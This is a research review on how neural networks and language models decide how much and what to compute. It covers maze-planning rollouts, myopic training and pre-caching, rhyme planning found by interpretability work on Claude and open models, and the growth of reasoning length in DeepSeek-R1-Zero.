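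Thinking itself earns no reward or penalty, but it leaves less time for collecting rewards. A rollout takes 120/400 = 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile roughly when it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average. The network had no built-in rule for when to use rollouts. After training on eight million mazes, it used one on about 30% of its turns.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether the network used its rollouts well. When they forced it to perform rollouts just after it had found the reward, its next route became shorter with each additional rollout, up to at least 15. Most of this gain vanished when they blocked the rollouts' results from reaching the network, so the content of the rollouts mattered, not just the extra computation. The network collected fewer rewards in a maze when they forbade rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but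 scattered them at random through the episode.

The scattering test holds the total amount of thinking fixed, so it shows that the network gained from thinking at the times it chose, not just from thinking 30% of the time. But the network could still have timed its thinking well by responding to difficulty. It performed more rollouts when it was far from the reward and at the start of a new route, and both are signs of a hard decision.

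The network's behavior after a rollout is more revealing. A successful rollout made the network more likely to take the first move it had imagined, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. A successful rollout also made another rollout less likely. The maze and the distance to the reward were the same, and the only change was that the network now had a route, which made further thinking less valuable. A rule based only on the maze would have led to just as much further thinking.

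Smaller networks often performed more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size performed more early in training than later. This is what we would expect if networks learn to think more when thinking helps more, because a network that already acts well without rollouts gains less from them. The Sokoban agent may have changed in a similar way. The benefit of forced thinking steps appeared within its first 70 million steps of training, then slowly shrank on medium levels while staying stable on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent had become better at judging when to think, but it may equally have come to need less thinking on medium levels.

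Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the maze game. People paused for longer in situations where the network was more likely to perform a rollout, but the correlation was weak, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance from the reward. Distance alone predicted people's pauses better than the network did, with a correlation of 0.27. The human data give little reason to think that, beyond the effect of distance, people and the network judge similarly when planning is useful.

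### Choosing which computation to perform

The network in the maze game controls how much it thinks, but its rollouts always follow its current policy. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) let a recurrent network choose among several "mental actions", each with a penalty, and a separate module returned the result. Training maximised the reward from the network's final choice minus the total penalty for thinking, which is the objective that metareasoning theory prescribes. Callaway's 2017 guessing program used hand-built estimates of the value of more information, whereas this network had to learn its own representation of the problem.

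In the simplest task, the network chooses between two or three snacks of unknown value. It can consider a snack and receive a noisy reading of how good it is. Considering the same snack again costs 0.005, and switching to another costs 0.12. The readings are poor: true values have a standard deviation of 4.33, and the noise has one of 7. The best possible estimate after n readings with average x̄ is approximately

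x̄ × n(4.33²) / (n(4.33²) + 7²)

since the average value is close to zero. One reading of 10 therefore justifies an estimate of only about 2.8, and a second reading of 10 raises it to about 4.3.

Researchers had already worked out the optimal strategy for this task, so this is one of the few cases where they can compare a network's choice of computations with the best available. The optimal strategy takes only readings that could change the decision, so it prefers snacks whose value is still uncertain and concentrates on the two that currently look best. If the estimates are 8, 7 and 1, another reading of the third snack will almost never change the decision, but another reading of either of the others might.

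The network learned both preferences. It tended to turn to snacks that it had considered less, and in the three-snack task it increasingly ignored the worst one. The combination matters more than either preference alone because the ignored snack is also the one the network has the least information about, so a rule of always considering the most uncertain snack would send it back to that one. The network stayed away because considering that snack further was unlikely to affect its choice. This is the clearest case so far of a network allocating computation by its value rather than by difficulty or uncertainty.

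Chen and colleagues could also decode the ideal estimates, and how certain the network should be of them, almost perfectly from its internal state. Each new reading moved the state by a smaller amount than the last, as the formula requires. To show that the network uses these estimates to choose which snack to consider next, the researchers would have to edit them and see whether its choice changed.

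A second task required planning. The network had to choose a path through a branching tree of 11 states, with a gain or loss at each. Before setting off, it could look up any state if it had already looked up the state leading there, and each look-up deducted 0.24 from its reward. The gains and losses ranged from 1 to 8, so this deduction was usually small compared with what a look-up might reveal. The network preferred to extend the paths that had accumulated the most reward so far. This is a sensible way to search when nothing is known about the states ahead, and eye-tracking showed that people did the same. The preference became stronger when the deduction was larger, so the choice of what to examine changed in the expected direction, unlike the total amount of stalling in Sokoban.

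The network did not always use the answers correctly. When a look-up revealed a gain, it correctly raised its preference for the state leading there, but when both branches beyond a state turned out to be bad, it failed to lower its preference for that state. This error had surprisingly little effect on its behaviour, which shows that a network can choose its computations well without doing the underlying arithmetic correctly.

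In a third task, the network had to simulate stepping through a fixed loop of nine objects to decide whether an offer was worth accepting. It simulated the next object in order 97% of the time. This was partly due to the training, because the researchers penalised irrelevant simulations during the first quarter of it to help the network find the right strategy at all.

The mental actions in these tasks return facts about the world that the network could not have worked out for itself, such as a reading of a snack's value or the reward at a state, so one can object that the network is looking rather than thinking. Chen and colleagues anticipate this and reply that retrieving a memory or running a simulation plays the same role in a decision as looking something up, because each supplies information but uses resources. The reply seems adequate if the question is whether a network can learn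 to choose well among such actions. But pure computation is harder to choose well, because the agent has to predict what it will gain from facts it already has. The Sokoban agent faces this problem whenever it circles, since it sees nothing new on the board when it gets back to where it began.

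## Whether language models compute now for the sake of later words

An ordinary language model can't change how many layers it runs, but it could divide their computation between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. Researchers began looking for this because a model's activations at one token often contain information about more than the next token.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed that the activations of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, can contain information about the token after next. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues "New York City". At "in" it only has to predict "New", so they tested whether its activations there also contain "York". They copied the activations from one token and one layer into a run on an unrelated prompt, which they had trained to bring out such information. The model then matched its original choice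 for the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a rule that guesses each token from the one before it.

The model may have worked out "York" only in the second run, when "New" was already in place and the remaining layers could finish the computation. Other methods, including linear probes, were about 25 percentage points less accurate. The researchers tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model gave its next token a probability of at least 90%, but 26% where the probability was below 30%.

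Information about later words fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families as they continued ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing common tokens, although they had only 1,000 texts to learn from and may have missed some of the information. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline in reasoning traces, with the information reaching further ahead only on tasks that follow a regular pattern.

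### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways that information about later tokens could get into the activations. The model might be pre-caching, which means computing features now because they will help with later tokens. Or it might leave "breadcrumbs", features that help to predict the next token and happen to help with later ones too. For example, to predict "New" in a sentence about an arena in New York, a model has to work out which city the arena is in, and it can then predict "York" with little extra computation.

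Reading the activations can't distinguish between these explanations, so Wu and colleagues changed the training. Their method, myopic training, blocks gradients from later tokens' losses to earlier activations. The model can still learn to use earlier activations when processing later tokens, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful for that purpose, so any help they give must come from breadcrumbs.

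More precisely, weights θ* are myopic if setting θ = θ* minimises

ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ*, θ) + ℓ₃(θ*, θ*, θ) + …

In each term, the last entry stands for the weights that process the current token, and the other entries stand for the weights that processed earlier tokens. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model of any kind. It can't be negative, and it is zero if a model can do equally well without preparing for later tokens. In practice, researchers estimate the gap from two trained networks, so the estimate also includes any difference in how well the two kinds of training work.

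Wu and colleagues first built a task that a short-sighted network should fail. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a flag. If the flag is 0, it simply has to return x. If the flag is 1, it has to return

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten previous numbers. The network can compute the sine of each number in its first layer as the number arrives, then add up ten stored sines in its second. No answer ever depends on the sine of the current number, so that computation can only help later. A network that hasn't prepared must compute ten sines at once.

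| How often the flag is 1 | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues scaled the losses to make the rows comparable. On that scale, a network that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little about the sums. In the ordinary networks, probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second, as the storing method requires. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

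When the flag is 1 only 1% of the time, a given sine has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being used at any of the next ten positions, so more than 90% of the stored sines were never used. Storing them all still made sense, because the network could not predict the flags and apparently had spare capacity. But this also means it did not have to choose whether to store a sine at any particular position.

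Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. With the longer padding, the ordinary network improved and got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic network's accuracy on these fell from 39% to 5%. Ordinary training seems to have taught the network to use the zeros as working space. Myopic training does not encourage this, and the longer input probably makes the relevant digits harder to find.

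### How much preparation there is in ordinary text

Ordinary text rewards preparation much less than these tasks do, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens:

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the next token, with past activations from the ordinary network | 3.26 |
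| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 and the myopic network's by 1.93, a myopia gap of 0.12. The myopic network therefore got 94% of the benefit from breadcrumbs alone. At the start of a text, the myopic network was slightly better, because it could use all its capacity for the next token. It fell behind as the text went on and the ordinary network's preparation began to help.

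The small gap of 0.12 could still result from a large trade-off. For example, preparing for later tokens might raise the loss by 0.50 through worse immediate predictions and lower it by 0.62 through better later ones. The third row of the table shows a test for this. The network in that row received its past activations from the trained ordinary network, so it did not need to prepare anything itself, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. Preparing for later tokens apparently did little harm to the ordinary network's immediate predictions.

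Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They started from models that were already trained because they had too little data to train the largest ones from scratch. Myopic training therefore had to undo preparation the models had already learned, and some of the gap may reflect incomplete recovery from that disruption. But the passages were only 64 tokens long, which left no room for preparation over longer distances and could make the gap too small. In the 410-million-parameter model, the training signal from immediate predictions was larger throughout training than the signal from all later predictions.

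If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for the same activations, separating the two tasks should help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer two forward passes for each token. One pass produces activations for later tokens to read, and the other predicts the next token. Later tokens can read the prediction pass's activations only within a short window. This separation lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion.

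Much of the improvement came from the extra computation. A control version also had two passes, but used the same activations to make the prediction and to provide information to later tokens. It improved on an ordinary transformer by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the two roles added about 0.02 more, and this gain was almost the same at all five sizes. The design's advantage grows with scale, as Monea and colleagues emphasise, but all of that growth comes from the extra pass. Predicting and preparing seem to compete only mildly, and the competition doesn't get noticeably stronger up to 1.7 billion parameters. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per size.

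### Where individual features come from

Comparing losses shows how much preparation helps overall, but not which features it produces. To find out, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal for the activations at one token and one layer into three parts: direct learning from the next prediction, pre-caching from later predictions, and circuit sharing, the side effect of using the same weights at every position.

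To calculate the parts, they recomputed the gradients while treating the chosen activations as constants. The direct part is the resulting change in the gradient of the next token's loss, the pre-cached part is the change in the gradient of the later losses, and the shared part is the gradient that remains. The three add up exactly to the full training signal.

They then trained a network and used probes to find the directions in its activations that represented particular features. They repeated the training run with the same starting weights and data order, and at every step they estimated how far each part of the training signal pushed the activations towards their final values along those directions.

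One of their networks learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. At any moment, some discs could change colour without changing which moves are legal. The network still represents the squares under these discs, though less accurately than the squares that affect which moves are legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the signal.

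| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares with no immediate use, direct learning had no clear effect, pre-caching had a small effect and circuit sharing had the largest. The network seems to represent these squares mostly because the same weights have to represent them at other points in the game, when they do matter. Finding them in the activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is preparing for later moves. These results come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

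Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny four-layer models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. A gap of 0.76 means the myopic models typically gave the true next token less than half the probability that the ordinary models did. The gap is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2.

The two gaps aren't directly comparable, even apart from the differences in models and data. Wu and colleagues let a later token's loss train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values for attention. Rofin and colleagues describe a stricter version that blocks this too. That would make their myopic models worse at retrieving information as well as preparing it, so some of the 0.76 gap is probably unrelated to pre-caching.

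In these models, probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well with either kind of training, so simple grammar doesn't seem to depend on pre-caching. The exception was a feature that tracked how far into the story a token came. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did.

### Features that act on later tokens

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues used a different test on the finished Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, gave them 14,565 features to study. They removed each feature at tokens where it was most active and measured how much the model's predictions changed over roughly the next ten tokens:

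Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the next prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and the later ones by 0.3 in total, Q is 3. Many features had Q values between about 0.1 and 1, but a feature for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets scored 0.002, and one for class and method definitions in programs scored over 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were unusually common among both the highest and lowest values.

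The high ratios in code may reflect preparation, since a class definition constrains what can follow many lines later, but they may also come from tiny denominators. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain, such as the bracket after a function's name, and removing a feature just before one of these will barely change the next prediction, whatever the feature does. Strengthening the features with high Q did make the model write more code and punctuation, which supports their link with code but doesn't rule out tiny denominators as the reason for their high Q.

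Features that mainly serve later tokens contributed less to predicting those tokens from current activations than features that mainly serve the next token. This is the opposite of what one might expect. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then measured how closely each feature lined up with the directions the maps used most. This alignment was negatively correlated with Q, which is higher for features that mainly serve later tokens.

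Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about the kind of look-ahead that Pal and colleagues measured, but it shows much less about how far models pre-cache, because a pre-cached feature need not resemble any future token. In the sine task, a stored sine didn't reveal any later answer by itself, because each answer also depended on the flag and nine other numbers. A linear map from current activations to later answers would have found almost nothing, even though the network was pre-caching at every position.

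### How far ahead the preparation reaches

Probes are an awkward way to measure how far ahead a model plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that studies using them fix the distance in advance, and that a probe may compute part of the answer itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* describes an alternative in which researchers compressed a model's activations while it read a prompt, from every layer except the last, into one of a limited set of codes. They did the same for the last layer's activations at each token the model then wrote. They measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

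When small models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, this information dropped to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the models received a shuffled list of links between numbered nodes and had to write a route from a start node to a goal, but here the prompt's activations stayed informative along the whole route. On short routes with two intermediate nodes, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, which could mean that the model works backwards from the goal.

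Each puzzle also had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. On short puzzles that the model solved, its activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't write as about the decoy. On longer puzzles the ratio was 1.45, and the model solved only 60% of them. The researchers also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which should encourage preparation, but found no consistent difference.

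The contrast between grammar and path-finding comes partly from the tasks. A grammar allows many continuations, so the start of a sentence does little to determine the tenth token after it, whereas a list of links allows only two correct routes. Mutual information would therefore differ between the tasks even if both models prepared equally well. The researchers caution that their measure is suited to comparing trends within one setting and isn't an absolute score for planning. The measure also can't show whether a model uses the information, and Ma and Rui found that most models didn't use rhyme information that probes could detect at a line break.

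### Choosing between the next token and later ones

Prediction training can reward a network for using capacity to help predict later tokens. The myopic networks failed where preparation was essential and did somewhat worse on ordinary text. But in these experiments, gradient descent made the tradeoff between current and later predictions during training. It combines a feature's effects on immediate and later losses over a huge number of examples, and strengthens the feature if doing so lowers the total loss. The finished network may then compute that feature wherever the usual cues appear, whether or not it is likely to be useful for that particular text.

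The networks that Moosa and colleagues trained on arithmetic came closer to choosing case by case how much to pre-cache, because the amount depended on how much of the expression they could already work out. However, the answer required every part of the expression, so the task couldn't show whether the networks would pre-cache less for something they might never use.

A modified sine task could test this. A cue at the start of each sequence would indicate whether the flag would be 1 at one position in a hundred or at every second position, and the immediate task would sometimes be easy and sometimes hard enough to take up most of the network's capacity. Researchers could then use probes to measure how accurately the network stored each sine. If the network had only learned a fixed habit, the cue would not affect accuracy. If a hard immediate task reduced accuracy by the same amount under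 either cue, the immediate work would simply be leaving less capacity for preparation. A network that weighed the immediate task against preparation would drop the sines mainly when the immediate task was hard and the cue made them unlikely to be needed.

Such a network should also respond sensibly to a cue for an intermediate frequency that was absent from its training. Steering its internal representation of the cue should change what it stores, even when the numbers and flags stay the same.

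For language, researchers would have to compare the same feature across contexts. Rofin and colleagues averaged Q over several texts for each feature, which hides any variation between contexts. Computer programs would be a natural place to look, because some variables are used repeatedly after they are defined and others never are. A model that allocated its computation strategically would prepare more for a variable when the surrounding code made later use more likely, even if the next token was equally hard to predict either way. Researchers would also need to show that this extra preparation made the model worse at predicting the next token, since a model with enough capacity for both wouldn't have to trade one for the other.

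## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A poet writing a rhyming couplet can choose the last word of the second line before starting that line, or write most of the line and then look for a rhyme. A language model that chose early would be pre-caching over a longer distance than researchers usually find in ordinary text, and the choice could affect every word in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They found evidence that the model planned its rhymes, although they had expected it to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

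### Tracing a rhyme back to its source

A single number inside a language model often contributes to many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature might respond to the word "rabbit", and another to words that rhyme with "it".

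To explain a particular output, the researchers replace the MLPs with these features, keep the original model's attention patterns, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then work backwards from the output token to calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, directly or through other features. They remove the minor contributions and group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram, called an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude produces the output. They test this hypothesis by suppressing or strengthening the features in Claude itself and seeing what it writes.

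In their main example, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude, taking the most probable token at each step, continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back to the line break between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be the same ones that respond when Claude reads those words, not features specific to planning.

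### Changing the planned word

The researchers then edited the features at the line break. In one experiment, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and looked at how Claude finished the line. In another, they let Claude write the whole second line and estimated the probability of each last word from 500 samples.

| Edit at the line break | Ending, with the rest of the line fixed | Last word, with the whole line rewritten |
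|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and insert "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Replace the "it" sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

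The row for "green" is the best evidence that Claude writes towards the planned word. "Like a starving green" makes little sense, and Claude rarely finished the fixed line with "green". When it could write the whole line, it ended with "green" 73% of the time, although the researchers had inserted the feature at only a third of the strength. It wrote lines that suited the word, such as "freeing it from the garden's green".

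The traced plan doesn't account for everything Claude writes from this prompt. A third of the unedited lines ended in "it", and suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" barely changed that share. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also didn't make "habit" more common in rewritten lines, although one might expect it to if "habit" were simply the next candidate.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced why Claude wrote "like" in the original line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead. They also tried the "green" edit at each token, and it changed the ending only when they applied it at the line break.

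To test this beyond one poem, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The 70% therefore measures how strongly these features can control an ending when researchers manipulate them, not how often Claude plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or Claude may have improvised.

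"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are selected successes, and even those explanations cover a small part of what the model computes. The paper presents the poem as proof that such a mechanism exists in this model.

### Criteria for a plan

Later studies agree that something must affect what the model writes to count as a plan, but their other criteria differ, which explains much of the apparent disagreement in their results.

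*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Jatin Nainani and colleagues, counts a case as planning only if the model has a feature that promotes a particular future token. Suppressing that feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the future one, and remove the future token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the model writes the future token, the researchers classify the case as improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the future token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

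Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the conditions, and the features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the end. On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and it could switch between the two from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 was already promoting "sort". Without that feature, the model started a different program, which failed its tests.

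Another of their examples is less convincing. They trace the "2" in a formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", about 160 tokens earlier. A first-layer feature can combine very little information from the text, so it probably doesn't represent a plan for this formula. Suppressing it could have disrupted the model in some other way that happened to remove the "2".

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. They studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

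In their simplest test, the researchers had models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made the model worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them fivefold in models that had failed made "an" much more likely. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers froze the models' other features, so the "accountant" features seem to work mainly through intermediate features that promote the right article.

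Couplets were harder, and the larger Qwen models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then made the model attend back to the first line and fetch the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. They then removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply it again with the new sound still in place. The model produced the new rhyme no more often after the line it had written with the new sound than after its original line. They conclude that these models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

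That conclusion overstates the evidence for forward planning. A model that improvises must also retrieve the first line's rhyming sound, so changing that sound will change the ending even if the model chose no word in advance. Backward planning better distinguishes planning from improvising, because a model that improvises has no chosen ending to prepare the line for.

### Where open models plan

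Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for first lines with another, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activation of a single token at the end of a new first line. This often switched the rhyme in the second line.

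They then tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, and asking the model to fill in the missing word. This left the model only the rest of the second line to work from, but it still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, both for ordinary lines and for lines written under steering. For example, steering changed the ending of one line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", and "sun and" makes "rain" a likely next word.

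This test can detect weaker preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's, because their steering stayed on and could produce the new rhyme whatever the line contained. But it doesn't show that the preparation started early, since choosing "sun and" just before the end of the line would be enough for a positive result. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried much of the rhyme information forward, which mostly affected predictions towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Open models therefore seem to plan a few words ahead more often than a whole line ahead.

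Activations at the line break affect the rhyme in few of the models tested. Ma and Rui replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in the other models they tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still relied on the rhyming word in the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer of rhyme information to the line break. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right sound as a success, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemma had chosen a specific word, as Claude seems to have done, or had only moved the required sound to the line break.

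In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Claude's pattern in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a word's features at the line break usually made that word the first in the new line, without changing the rhyme. Jacopin then copied all the activations at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This test doesn't depend on having found the right features, so it is good evidence that these small models don't store the rhyme at the line break. They could still store it at the rhyming word, where Maar and colleagues applied most of their steering.

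Planning generally increases with size within a family of models, but size alone doesn't determine where it happens. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters plans at the line break, while the larger Llama with 70 billion doesn't. Training after pretraining may also affect planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the base models, though the base models planned too. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B did well on the programming problems that its instruction-tuned version solved by improvising, but worse on those that involved planning.

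Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction training only weakly encourages models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" for the next prediction, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistake.

### A plan as a use of computation

Claude's plan changes what later layers compute. Once "rabbit" is active, they can prepare a comparison that leads to it. But the plan doesn't change how many layers run, and Claude can't delay within a line until its plan improves, as the Sokoban agent can. None of these studies tested whether a model plans more when planning is more useful. Claude may have improvised in some of the poems where the researchers found no planned word, but nobody has checked whether a rhyme was easy to find at the last moment in those poems.

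The experiment with articles gives some reason to doubt that planning is so selective. Hanna and Ameisen found about as many planning features active when the answer was "a" as when it was "an". Suppressing these features did almost no harm when the answer was "a", because the models default to "a". The models apparently computed the coming noun whether or not they needed it to choose the article. This may not have wasted any computation, since the noun would soon be useful anyway, but it doesn't look like a decision about whether to plan.

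Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. In an online discussion of whether prediction training produces mesa-optimisers, he wrote that results about planning ahead don't convince him, because such planning "can still be purely epistemic in a relevant sense". On this view, a model can work out the end of a line simply to form better beliefs about the words before it. If w stands for a possible last word, a good predictor could use

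P(next word) = Σ P(line ends in w) × P(next word | line ends in w)

where the sum runs over all possible last words. Suppose a model gives "rabbit" a probability of 60% and "habit" 40%, and that "like" comes next half the time in lines ending in "rabbit" but a tenth of the time in lines ending in "habit". The model should give "like" a probability of 0.34. If researchers remove "rabbit" from consideration, the probability falls to 0.10. The model would change its line much as Claude did, without preferring any ending.

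Lindsey and colleagues argue that Claude does more than predict its own output, because it considers several endings and works backwards from the one it favours. Holding several candidates is weak evidence, since an uncertain forecast also contains several possibilities. Working backwards is stronger evidence, because a network can't evaluate every possible last word in a few dozen layers. It has to activate a few promising ones and use them to direct its later computation. Demski grants that forming good beliefs involves agency in principle, especially when time is short. Prediction can therefore include choosing what to think about, as Taylor argued, even if the model has no goal beyond predicting well.

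The reply is weaker evidence that Claude weighs the value of its thoughts. In the traced circuit, the sound of "it" directly activates "rabbit" and "habit", and the researchers found no step that compares the benefit of considering these words with the benefit of computing something else. A learned association between sounds and words could produce the same candidates every time, even on lines where Claude would have found a good rhyme without them.

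## How reasoning models learn how long to think

A language model that plans a rhyme still runs the same number of layers for each word. A reasoning model can also compute for longer, because it keeps thinking until it writes its end-of-thinking marker. At each step, the network assigns a probability to this marker, as it does to every other token, so training can change how much the model computes by changing that probability.

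If a model gave the marker the same probability p at every step, its thinking would last 1/p tokens on average, which is 1,000 tokens if p is 0.001 and 4,000 if training lowers p to 0.00025. In a real model, p varies from step to step. Training could lower it everywhere, so the model thinks longer about everything, or only where more thinking tends to improve the answer. Both would increase the average length, but only the second would be a step towards strategic allocation.

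### The growth of thinking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of such growth is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting the right markers around its thinking and its answer. The reward did not depend on the length of the response.

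The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question (16 in this case) and compares them:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If half the answers to a question are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −1. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

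Over 10,400 training steps, the model's thinking grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

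The developers did cut answers off, at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. Both length and accuracy jumped when they raised the limit, which suggests that the old one had been cutting off useful thinking. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that a cut-off answer can go unrewarded even if its reasoning was sound. Growth in length can also level off well below the limit. In two of the projects the survey covers, the average length settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000 and at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000.

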